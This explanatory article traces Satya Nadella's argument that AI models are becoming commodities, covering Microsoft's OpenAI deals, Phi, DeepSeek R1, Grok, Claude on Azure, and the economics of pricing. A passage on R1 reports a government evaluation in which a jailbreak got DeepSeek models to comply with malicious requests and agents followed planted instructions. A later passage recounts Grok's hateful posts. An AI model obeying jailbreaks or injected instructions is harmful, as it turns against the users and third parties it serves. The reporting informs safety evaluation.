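# Satya Nadella on the commoditization of AI models, open-weight models and Microsoft's multi-model platform

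## Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI and its first alternatives, 2019 to 2024

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues that no single artificial intelligence (AI) model will win the market and that openly published models will keep the commercial ones in check. He thinks the lasting value lies in cloud platforms, applications, and the data and know-how of the firms that use them. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he described a shift from "any one frontier model" to an ecosystem in which many firms have their own AI capability.

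That position combines three claims: there will be several winners, models will become interchangeable, and profit will go to the layers around the model. Some of these could be true without the others. Several makers could survive with very different models, as carmakers do, and interchangeable models would not by themselves determine who makes money. The position also suits Microsoft, which sells the platform. Yet for several years Microsoft's own AI products relied largely on one supplier, OpenAI.

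### Models, hosts and who gets paid

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. Training adjusts the function's billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions are good. The finished product is a file of these weights, which anyone with the right computers could copy and run. Makers of closed models keep the file and sell access to the model, while makers of open-weight models (Nadella usually says "open source") publish the file. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

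Most customers rent the specialized chips that large models need from a hyperscaler, a company with data centers around the world. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, competes mainly with those of Amazon and Google. An employer pays for an application such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the application's maker pays a model maker, the model maker pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys chips, mostly from Nvidia. When the model is open-weight, its maker may collect nothing, while the other companies still charge for what they supply. Commoditization happens when rival products become such close substitutes that buyers choose mainly on price. Nadella in effect forecasts that this will happen to the model layer but not to the layers where Microsoft earns most.

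### The OpenAI partnership

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in the research company OpenAI, which would move its services to Azure and make Microsoft its preferred partner for commercializing new technology. OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. It said that its research needed a great deal of capital for computing, and that building a product to raise the money would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license some of the technology it developed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as a system able to master more fields than any human, each to the level of a world expert.

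Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI also gained it "a prominent cloud-computing customer" (Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*), so much of the money was going to come back. Nadella told The New York Times, in remarks excerpted in *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, that the billion might be spread over a decade or more and would feed back into Microsoft's business as OpenAI bought computing. Testifying years later in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, he still called the investment "a fairly big decision" because it used scarce resources, and attributed it to Microsoft's ethos as "a platform and partner company", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

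The fullest public account of the terms is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's antitrust regulator. Microsoft invested again in March 2021 and put in $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion. Under the 2019 agreements, only Microsoft could commercialize the partnership's output; OpenAI also gained that right in 2021. By 2023 Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from the rights OpenAI kept and some exceptions, including AGI. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure. Amazon's cloud customers had to get OpenAI's models from OpenAI or Microsoft.

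Microsoft had no vote in how OpenAI was run. The first two agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but Microsoft never did so, and the 2023 agreement removed the right. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, much of it through supplying computing power, but did not control it.

Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. OpenAI could not easily buy computing elsewhere, and Microsoft was building AI features into its Bing search engine, Microsoft 365 and Windows. Microsoft had its own language models, including the Turing family, but customers whom the CMA surveyed for a separate cloud inquiry rated OpenAI's as the best available.

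The risk of this dependence became public on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. Two days later it announced it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab, and on 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there. By the evening of 21 November, Altman was OpenAI's chief executive again.

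During these events, Nadella told the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft's customers would be safe even if OpenAI disappeared the next day. He said Microsoft had the rights to OpenAI's technology and the people, computing and data to carry on with it. "We are below them, above them, around them", he said of OpenAI, explaining that Microsoft tuned the low-level software, built the tools and ran the infrastructure. He called it silly to think that one small company would make all the difference, and said Microsoft was "not single-threaded".

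Microsoft did hold a licence, and the CMA's later account supports the claim that it could have gone on serving the models it already had. Whether it could have built their successors alone was never tested. In the same interview, Nadella spoke of "key person risk" and offered a place to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, which suggests that he did not think the licence was enough. He was saying that Microsoft had rights to the best model, not yet arguing that models are interchangeable.

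Nadella also wanted changes, and told Bloomberg that Monday that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023). In December Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board, but it gave up that right in July 2024. The two companies began to loosen the exclusivity in January 2025.

### Why a cloud company gains from cheap models

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If printers get cheaper, more people buy them and ink sales rise. AI models and computing are complements, and so are models and the applications built on them.

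Suppose a firm will pay up to $10 for a batch of AI work that needs both a model and rented computing. If one company owns the only good model and charges $6 for it, the cloud host and the application maker have at most $4 to divide. If competition lowers the model's price to $1, they have up to $9. Customers who value the work at only $5, and were priced out before, may now buy it too.

A cloud host keeps the saving from cheaper models only if its hosting is hard to replace. Amazon and Google rent out much the same machines, and an open-weight model runs on any of them, so price competition could pass the whole saving on to customers. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and shared in its revenue, so a collapse in model prices would have hurt that investment while helping the rest of its business.

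Others saw the model layer this way before Nadella did. In early 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng considered who would win and lose if models became a commodity (*What If Large Language Models Become a Commodity?*, 2024). He cited a public leaderboard on which users vote between anonymous chatbots. Google's Bard had just climbed to third place, close behind the latest GPT-4, and an open-weight model from the French start-up Mistral was competitive with a version of GPT-3.5. The know-how was spreading, and many small teams seemed able to train a good model. Meta sells advertising and has no cloud business renting out models, so it had a strong reason to give its own away and avoid depending on another company's platform. Start-ups that had used up their capital building a model would suffer. Ng thought many of the best opportunities lay in applications.

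Ng thought Microsoft and Google would gain more from a dominant closed model tied to their own clouds, but would still do fine without one by offering whichever models caught on. This was more precise than the later slogan that value moves to the platform. On his ranking, commoditization was Microsoft's second-best outcome, and the best was roughly what it had in 2023. Offering a wide choice of models was insurance against losing that position.

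### Llama and Mistral on Azure

Microsoft had started offering alternatives to OpenAI's models before the board crisis. On 18 July 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced that Azure customers could run and adapt Llama 2, Meta's new open-weight family, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Developers would also be able to run it on Windows PCs. Llama 2 joined the Azure AI model catalog, a forerunner of what Microsoft now calls Foundry. The catalog, then in public preview, let customers find, compare, customize and deploy models without managing the underlying machines. Meta named Microsoft its "preferred partner", but the partnership was not exclusive. Amazon's cloud and the model-sharing site Hugging Face also offered Llama 2, as Windows Central noted in *Microsoft and Meta expand their AI partnership with Llama 2*, so what Microsoft could sell was the computing and tools for using the model.

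Microsoft next added Mistral 7B, a small open model from Mistral, to the catalog in November 2023, and on 26 February 2024 it announced a multi-year partnership with the company. Mistral would train and run its flagship models on Azure, Microsoft would sell those models to its customers, and the two would explore building specialized models, including some for European public services. Customers could pay for Mistral's models with money they had already committed to spend on Azure, one of the things a host can offer that a model maker cannot.

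Mistral's flagship model, Mistral Large, was closed, unlike the models the company had become known for. *Mistral AI Extends Its Portfolio* lists both Mistral Large and Mistral Small as closed. The deal therefore gave Azure a second commercial supplier but did little for open-weight models. Mistral Large launched first on Azure and Mistral's own platform, and by May it was also on Amazon's cloud.

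Regulators took an interest in the Mistral deal at once. Microsoft had not mentioned at first that it was also investing €15 million in Mistral, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Partnership with Mistral AI Survives UK CMA Scrutiny*. The European Commission said in February that it would look at the deal. In Britain, the CMA invited comments on 24 April for its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024). It was also gathering information on Microsoft's deal with Inflection, another model maker, and on Amazon's investment in Anthropic, Fortune (2024) reported.

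The CMA dropped the Mistral case within about three weeks. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) sets out its reasons. Microsoft's €15 million had bought convertible bonds that would turn into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, with no board seat and no veto. Mistral had contracted for most of its computing elsewhere and was free to sell its models through anyone. The CMA's test was whether a deal makes the model company so dependent that its partner can steer it, and this deal clearly did not. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI was about 800 times larger.

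The two deals show Microsoft lining up several suppliers, but they are weak evidence that customers saw those suppliers as substitutes. The closest evidence in the Mistral announcement is a testimonial from Schneider Electric's chief AI officer, who found Mistral Large comparable to the best models and quicker to respond in one internal use. Favorable testimonials are expected in a seller's launch post, so this one is limited evidence.

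### The Phi models

Microsoft's researchers were meanwhile trying to get more out of very small models. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) focused on improving the training data rather than adding computing power and parameters, which were widely thought to improve performance fairly predictably. They argued that most public code is bad teaching material because it depends on files the reader cannot see, only sets options, or buries its logic in undocumented functions. A model, they reasoned, should learn faster from data that resembles a good textbook.

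The team's first model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and wrote short Python functions. To build its training set, the team asked GPT-4 to grade about 100,000 code samples by their value to a beginner. They trained a simple classifier on those grades and used it to filter a collection of 35 billion tokens down to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of synthetic textbooks. A model asked repeatedly for a textbook will produce much the same one each time, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader. Finally, GPT-3.5 wrote about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

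Tests on a smaller, 350-million-parameter version separate the effects of filtering and the textbooks. They used HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes functions from descriptions. Trained on unfiltered code, the small model stopped improving at about 12%. Filtering raised its score to nearly 18% with far less training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20%. The full-size model scored 29% before training on the exercises and 50.6% afterwards. GPT-3.5, which had generated the lessons, scored 47%, and GPT-4 scored 67%.

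Later versions moved beyond code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Li, Bubeck and colleagues reported that phi-1.5, again with 1.3 billion parameters, was comparable to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nearly all of their benchmarks. They also trained a version on filtered web pages alone. It scored under 3% on a set of school mathematics problems, where phi-1.5 got 40% by writing code, so filtering alone cannot explain phi-1.5's performance.

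By April 2024, Microsoft had a Phi model that could run on an ordinary phone. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it took up about 1.8 gigabytes and ran offline on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens a second. It scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, compared with 71% for GPT-3.5. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions scored 76% and 78%.

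The team removed some facts from the training data, such as the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day, to leave more of the small model's limited capacity for reasoning. This weakened phi-3-mini's general knowledge, and it scored 64% on the TriviaQA test, against 86% for GPT-3.5. Some scores also rose much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion, and the researchers suspected that their data mixture did not yet suit the larger size.

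Abdin, Eldan and colleagues used synthetic data throughout the training of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). They acknowledged that earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4, meaning that the models had learned to reproduce its abilities from its outputs. Phi-4 substantially beat GPT-4 at answering science and mathematics questions, which they took as evidence that their methods went beyond copying. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), training phi-4 took 21 days on 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips, or close to a million chip-hours. The main training run for phi-1 had taken only 770 chip-hours, on older chips.

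The standing objection to textbook-style data is that it inflates benchmark scores. Each phi-1 exercise describes a function for the model to complete, as HumanEval questions do, and training on these exercises produced the biggest jump in the HumanEval score. Even with no leaked answers, the model had practised the type of question on the test. Gunasekar and colleagues anticipated this objection. They screened the exercises for problems resembling HumanEval's, added other evaluations, and argued that the gains extended to abilities the exercises did not teach. To the related worry that models trained on other models' output grow narrower, they replied that phi-1 had a narrow task, on which a student model might well outperform its teacher. But they withheld some details of how they made the synthetic data, for commercial reasons, which made the result harder for outsiders to check.

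Microsoft's own later figures partly support the objection. The largest model in the Phi-3.5 update slightly outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, 79% to 77%. On Arena Hard, which uses difficult requests from real chatbot users, it scored 38 to GPT-4o-mini's 75. A critic would predict this combination of excellent exam results and middling performance on open-ended requests, though a small model's limited factual knowledge could explain part of the gap.

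Phi did not end Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. Microsoft trained it using OpenAI's models as teachers, and nobody proposed it as a replacement for GPT-4 in Copilot. In 2025 Microsoft added small reasoning and multimodal versions of phi-4, but by 2026 its larger ambitions had moved to the MAI models. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft trains these from scratch, adding some distillation from OpenAI's technology only at the very end. Phi is now mostly a research tool and an influence on other work. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) used phi-4 to generate synthetic text, and *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) returned to the textbook idea, organizing the synthetic material into whole books.

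## DeepSeek R1, Grok and the case against a single winner, December 2024 to October 2025

By late 2024 Azure offered Llama, Mistral and Phi alongside OpenAI's models, and Nadella was explaining in public why he expected the model market to stay divided. That December he discussed this at length on BG2, a podcast by the investors Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley. The full text appears in Wallstreetcn's *Microsoft CEO Nadella's latest 20,000-word insight* (2024). He predicted several winners among both clouds and models, with each large cloud carrying a range of models, but he did not flatly say that models had become commodities. He expected network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, to arise in applications.

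He also thought that a lead in models would be hard to keep, because a competitor could study what a finished model does or distill it without reading the lab's research. Terms of use forbid this but are hard to enforce, and Nadella compared it to piracy. He asked why anyone would spend heavily on a better model if copies arrive quickly and the network effects are in applications. "I think there will be a governor on how much people will chase", he said. The Verge later linked the remark to his reaction to DeepSeek.

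Nadella came closest to discussing commoditization when he praised Meta's Mark Zuckerberg for trying to make Llama the Linux of language models. Linux is a free operating system that many companies maintain together. Nadella said he would do the same in Meta's position, and that an alliance of companies might support such a model better than any single company.

Other parts of the interview fit this forecast less well. Nadella said that Microsoft and OpenAI had enjoyed "two years of runway pretty much uncontested", a remark also reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sees OpenAI as the "Google, Microsoft, or Meta"*. The successful AI products he listed were ChatGPT, Copilot, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's models on Azure, and Google's Gemini. All except Gemini relied mainly on OpenAI. He said Microsoft was not training a rival large model because it already had the rights to OpenAI's,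 which is a reason to value that contract but does not show that models are interchangeable.

### DeepSeek R1 and the Jevons paradox

A Chinese company, DeepSeek, tested the forecast within weeks. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek presented R1 as a match for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek was also about to charge other firms less than a tenth as much for its general model, V3, as Anthropic charged for Claude. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* quotes the software developer Simon Willison calling this a dramatic turn in the price war, provided the models really were equally good.

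Nadella praised DeepSeek's new model at Davos that week. On Monday 27 January, a few hours before the US market opened, he posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that as AI became more efficient its use would "skyrocket", making it "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Investors sold technology shares that day, and Nvidia lost about half a trillion dollars in market value, according to Windows Central. The post can be read both as reassurance for investors, as Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) did, and as a serious economic claim about DeepSeek and the future of AI, as Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) did.

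In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made power cheaper and people used many more engines.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, for a total of $1,000. If the price falls by 90%, to $1 per million, the firm spends more than before only if its use grows more than tenfold. At five times the use it pays $500, and at twenty times it pays $2,000.

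Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant at *e*, a tenfold price cut multiplies use by 10 to the power *e*, and spending by 10 to the power *e* − 1. With an elasticity of 0.7, use grows about fivefold and spending halves. With 1.3, use grows about twentyfold and spending doubles. Use rises in both cases, so the usage growth that AI companies report is not evidence that the paradox holds.

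The effect of a price cut on a cloud company also depends on why the price fell. If a model maker accepts a smaller profit, each token still needs the same computing, so any growth in use lets the host sell more of it. But if the price fell because the model became ten times more efficient, use must grow more than tenfold before the host sells more computing than it did before. DeepSeek's breakthrough was mainly in efficiency, which is the less favorable case for Azure.

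Microsoft reported its quarterly results two days after the post. According to Fortune, Nadella credited DeepSeek with "some real innovation" and said that when prices fall "people can consume more and there will be more apps written", much the same case that Bank of America analysts had made the day before. Nadella also marveled that a PC could now run a model that had recently needed a large computing system. This helps users more than cloud companies, which earn nothing when a model runs on a customer's own laptop.

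The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned the paradox in February, in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*. Patel said that AI was already so cheap, at about two cents per million tokens, that a further hundredfold cut would make little difference to him. He wanted smarter models and would pay a hundred times more for them.

Nadella replied that AI had to become both better and cheaper, and that a breakthrough like DeepSeek's gives buyers more performance per token. As evidence he cited the cloud, saying Microsoft had sold little of its database software in India when customers had to buy licences and servers, but far more once they could rent by the hour. He expected very cheap tokens for healthcare to matter even more in developing countries.

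The Indian example shows that a lower price can bring in customers who could not afford the old one, but Patel was describing someone who could already afford the product and found that it could not do the job. Nadella gave part of the best answer to this when he said that AI needs a lot of computing at "test time", while it is answering. A reasoning model does better on many problems when it generates more tokens, and an agent, a model that carries out a task through many steps, may call other programs repeatedly. When tokens are cheaper, the same budget can therefore get more intelligence from these systems, but only up to the limit of what the model can do. If buyers will pay a hundred times more for the smartest model, its maker has a product that nobody can easily replace.

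### The February 2025 argument

Patel also asked Nadella where the value in AI would end up, and his answer is the fullest early version of the case against a single winner. Nadella was most confident about hyperscalers. He said OpenAI's Sam Altman and others describe intelligence as growing with the logarithm of computing, which would mean that each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing by the same factor, such as ten. "Whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner", he said. AI products need storage and ordinary processors as well as specialized chips, and agents would need more of all three.

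Beyond that, Nadella said, things became "a little fuzzy". He recalled that when he was building Azure, investors told him Amazon had already won the cloud. He did not believe them, because he had learned from competing with Oracle and IBM that corporate customers insist on more than one supplier. He expected them to do the same with models. He thought consumer markets were different and that ChatGPT might keep its lead there.

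He then compared open models to Linux, which developed alongside Windows as an open alternative to a closed system. He expected a few closed models and at least one open one, which would act as "a real check" on any closed model that threatened to take the whole market. He also argued that if AI proved as powerful as people said, governments would not stand by while private companies took control of it.

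The history of Windows supports him less than he suggested, because an open alternative limits a closed product only where customers can switch to it. Linux became a strong competitor on servers, and Microsoft now rents out Linux machines on Azure. On the desktop, Linux never won more than a small share, and in 2001 a US appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft held a monopoly in PC operating systems. Many customers in that market were large companies with professional buyers, who may have wanted a second supplier, but their software ran on Windows.

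Governments are an uncertain check too. A state that fears one dominant AI company could break it up or fund a competitor, but it could also protect a national champion.

Patel's main objection was that people had once dismissed the cloud as "just a chip and a box", yet Microsoft and others had earned excellent margins from it. He argued that a company whose AI helped it build better AI might secure its lead in the same way. Nadella conceded the comparison. "At scale, nothing is commodity", he said, explaining that running data centers in more than 60 regions takes know-how that others find hard to copy. His point had been only about whether there would be a single winner. He wanted to be one of "a couple of winners" in a big market.

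Nadella's claim that there will be several winners is consistent with this concession, since the cloud has three large providers. But those providers are not interchangeable, as their margins show. If know-how gives model makers a similar advantage in running models at scale, a few of them could share the market and all keep their prices high. Nadella's claim that models become interchangeable therefore needs evidence other than the number of suppliers.

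Nadella made a separate claim about profit, telling Patel that the biggest winners would be the industries that used this abundant "commodity", not technology companies. If so, much of the benefit of cheap AI will go to customers, and hyperscalers may handle enormous volumes without earning an unusual share of the profit.

Nadella did not really answer the part of the objection about AI that improves AI. He said models would always need a hyperscaler's computing and storage, so one company was unlikely to win everything. But a lab with a growing lead could rent that computing or build its own, and a cloud company with no comparable model would have little bargaining power.

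### How an open model limits a closed model's price

The idea of an open model as a check can be made exact. A customer who already uses a closed model will stay only while its price is below this limit:

*price of the open model + value of the quality difference + cost of switching*

Suppose an insurer can process 100 claims with an open model for $2. Its current closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves $5 of staff time. Switching would mean rewriting instructions and repeating tests, at a cost of $1 when spread over the same claims. The insurer would therefore pay up to $8 for the closed model. If a new open model at the same price narrowed the quality difference to $1, that limit would fall to $4, even though the closed model was as good as before. A new customer would have no switching cost, so it would pay up to $7 in the first case and $3 in the second.

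Competition among hosts tends to keep the open model's price low, but the quality difference between it and a closed model depends on the job. The difference may be close to nothing for sorting emails and very large for designing a drug. Nadella and Patel could both be right, because the same open model can keep a closed model's price low for one use and barely affect it for another.

In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models called gpt-oss, and Microsoft quickly put them on Azure. Briggs (2025), in *CIO Talk*, reports that Azure charged 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens for the larger model. Customers could also download the models and run them on their own machines without paying either company. GPT-5, OpenAI's closed flagship, cost nearly ten times as much on Azure. Briggs attributes the difference to GPT-5's extra features, extensive safety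 testing and integration with Foundry's model router, which picks a model for each request to save money.

OpenAI and Microsoft evidently expected many customers to find GPT-5 worth the premium. However, these list prices do not show how many customers paid them or for what work. OpenAI also had no reason to give away a model good enough to threaten its best product. DeepSeek had no such product to protect in the American market, so its releases put more pressure on OpenAI's prices.

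### Hosting R1 and Grok on Foundry

Foundry, Azure's service for choosing and running models, makes it easier to switch models because a customer can try another one without changing its cloud, contract or security arrangements. Microsoft compared Foundry to WebLogic and WebSphere, older products that gave web applications a common base, and said it included more than 1,800 models. ProMarket has since pointed out that easy switching also favors what Azure itself sells. On its January 2025 earnings call, Microsoft advertised a wide selection of open models, but also that OpenAI's programming interfaces ran exclusively on Azure.

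Microsoft added R1 to Foundry on 29 January 2025, nine days after the model's release. DeepSeek had published the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use, so Microsoft could run its own copy. Microsoft processes Foundry customers' requests in its own data centers, and DeepSeek does not see the requests or the answers, whereas DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to DeepSeek, which stores it in China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee in May that the company did not let its employees use that app, even though it was selling access to the model.

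Microsoft said that it had tested R1 with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and with automated safety evaluations and security reviews. It did not publish detailed results at the launch, so customers could not check how thorough the testing was. By default, Azure also runs requests and answers through a separate filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which blocks anything it rates as medium or high severity. Customers could turn this filter off for R1. Those who run an open model on machines they rent and manage themselves have to add their own filter.

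Hosting a model on Azure protects the data but doesn't change the model's behavior, which is determined by its weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1. CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models in the evaluation. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Azure's filter might catch some of the harmful text, but it could miss an agent following a planted instruction to forward a file, because the agent's output may contain nothing that looks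 like hate or violence.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which openly promotes American AI. That is a reason to read its framing with care, but the differences are too large for framing to explain. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, because the cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. DeepSeek's low token prices made it look like a stronger check on closed models than it was by late 2025.

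At its Build conference on 19 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would offer Grok 3 and a smaller version, both from Elon Musk's company xAI, on Foundry. Musk appeared by video, although he was suing OpenAI and Microsoft at the time. The Grok models were closed, so Microsoft needed xAI's agreement to host them. Microsoft ran the models and billed customers itself, as it did with OpenAI's.

Days earlier, Grok had begun inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on Musk's social network, X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X, and xAI again blamed instructions rather than the underlying model. If xAI was right, the copy on Azure would not have behaved the same way, because it did not receive those instructions.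 But a business customer could still reasonably worry that a few lines of text could change the model's behavior so much.

Microsoft became more cautious with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, the day after the worst of the posts. That summer, the press reported that Microsoft was testing the model with a limited group of customers. Microsoft did not announce it for Foundry until 29 September, with the content filter on by default. This was nearly 12 weeks after the model's release, compared with nine days for R1. A platform that sells models under its own contract takes on some of the risk to its reputation, so it has a reason to treat them as different products even while it promotes the freedom to choose among them.

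Nadella nevertheless said he would welcome Anthropic's models, Gemini and any others to Azure, in an interview on 28 October 2025 at GitHub Universe, a conference for software developers (TBPN, 2025). He pointed out that Microsoft had long run competing products on its own systems, with Linux beside Windows and the free database Postgres beside its own SQL Server. He also repeated the Jevons argument, saying that Azure's revenue had far outgrown that of the server business it replaced, even as the price of each unit fell.

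Microsoft's GitHub was introducing a service called Agent HQ that put this idea into practice. A developer could give the same project to several coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude and Grok. Each would work on a separate copy of the code, and the developer would compare the results and choose what to keep. The service makes it easy to replace one model with another, but using several is worthwhile only because their work differs.

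## The "winner's curse" argument and Microsoft's own models, November 2025 to June 2026

About a week after the GitHub conference, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella again for *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, this time with Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They asked why the model companies would not end up with all the profit. Nadella replied that a model company may have a "winner's curse". It could do all the hard work, make a real breakthrough, and still be "one copy away" from seeing it commoditized.

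Nadella's reasoning starts with scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools, data, memory and permissions. A company with popular scaffolding, such as GitHub Copilot, decides which model gets each request, and Copilot's "auto" setting already makes that choice for the user. The company also gathers records of real work. It can train an open checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights from which training can continue) on those records and move most of its tasks to the resulting model. Nadella expected a fairly capable open model to always be available for this, but he also said that "the argument can be made both ways" and that time would tell.

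Economists use "winner's curse" to describe auctions in which the winner tends to overpay. When several companies bid for an oil field and none of them knows what it is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Nadella's model company can lose money even if it judged its model's value correctly at release, because others can imitate the model without paying for the research. How much it recovers depends on how long the imitation takes. If a lab spends $3 billion on a model that earns $300 million a month above its running costs, it breaks even after ten months. If a good copy arrives after five months and ends those profits, the lab gets back only half its money.

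### Anthropic's margins and models that learn on the job

Dylan Patel answered that Anthropic's gross margin on inference (running finished models for customers) had risen from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025. That year there were more Chinese open models than ever, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were all competitive.

At a 40% gross margin, a lab spends 60 cents on computing for each dollar of sales, and at 60% it spends 40 cents. A lab can raise its margin from 40% to 60% without changing its prices by cutting its computing costs by a third. In a commodity market, competitors would have forced Anthropic to pass most of such a saving on to customers, which did not happen if Dylan Patel's numbers are right. However, gross margin excludes the cost of training, so a lab can earn 60% on every sale and never recover its research spending. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against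 the claim that models are interchangeable than against the winner's curse.

Nadella granted that because models had improved so much, the idea of building a successful company by just wrapping one had "probably gotten debunked". His counterexample was an agent for Excel. Microsoft had put an OpenAI model inside the software, where it could work with formulas directly and correct its own mistakes, instead of looking at a picture of the screen. He said the builder of a tool like this would switch to another model if a model maker charged too much. He had relied on this price limit since February. It explains why margins cannot rise forever, but not why they had risen that year. The Excel agent also depended on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which other application makers do not have.

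The coding market was also an awkward case for Nadella, because Microsoft owned GitHub and a leading code editor, which gave it the scaffolding and the data, and it still lost customers to a better model. By Dylan Patel's count, GitHub Copilot's share of the market for coding agents fell in one year from nearly all of it to less than a quarter, while the market grew about tenfold, to a yearly rate of $5 billion to $6 billion. Nadella replied that a smaller share of a much bigger market could still be a good business, and that the competing agents stored their code on GitHub. In June 2026 he was franker with Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, saying that "Anthropic showed up with a model" and with a way of letting it work through a task in a loop.

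Dwarkesh Patel's own objection was about future models, which he expected would eventually learn on the job, as people do. Copies of one model could then work throughout the economy and pool what they learned. Each new customer would improve the model for the others, until switching to another model was no longer a realistic option.

Nadella agreed that if one model were deployed everywhere, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop", but he did not think this would happen. Developers were already using several coding models, and he compared models to databases, where no single product has taken over because companies choose different kinds for different uses. He expected some network effects from continual learning, but not in every industry, country and type of customer at once.

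The comparison with databases fits models whose weights stay fixed between releases. It does not fit the case Patel was asking about, because a database that runs an airline's bookings does not get better at it by also running a bank's accounts. By June Nadella himself no longer found the comparison sufficient. He told Thompson that he had first thought of models as simple services with no memory, then as something like databases, but "they're really more than that".

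### Claude on Azure and new terms with OpenAI

While Nadella was making this case, Microsoft was adding another frontier developer's models to Copilot. From 24 September 2025, customers could choose Anthropic's Claude in Researcher and in Copilot Studio, where they build agents (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft ran its own copies of R1 and Grok, but these Claude models ran outside its systems and under Anthropic's terms of service.

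A much larger deal followed on 18 November, when Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure, with the option to buy more, up to one gigawatt (Anthropic, 2025). In return, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Foundry customers got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, and Microsoft promised to keep Claude in its Copilot products. As with OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft was investing in a company that would spend heavily on Azure, but this time it got no exclusivity, and Claude became the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

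Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement twice in these months. OpenAI (2025) described the first version on 28 October 2025. Microsoft described the second on 27 April 2026, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
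| Where OpenAI can sell | Access through its programming interface (API) on Azure only until AGI, apart from US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| Revenue sharing | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays OpenAI nothing |

The October agreement also valued Microsoft's roughly 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

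Nadella had told his two interviewers that he did not want Azure to host only one company, because a customer that large would eventually build its own data centers. His technical reason was that a company that designs its data centers around one model's architecture is "one tweak away" from a breakthrough that makes the design obsolete.

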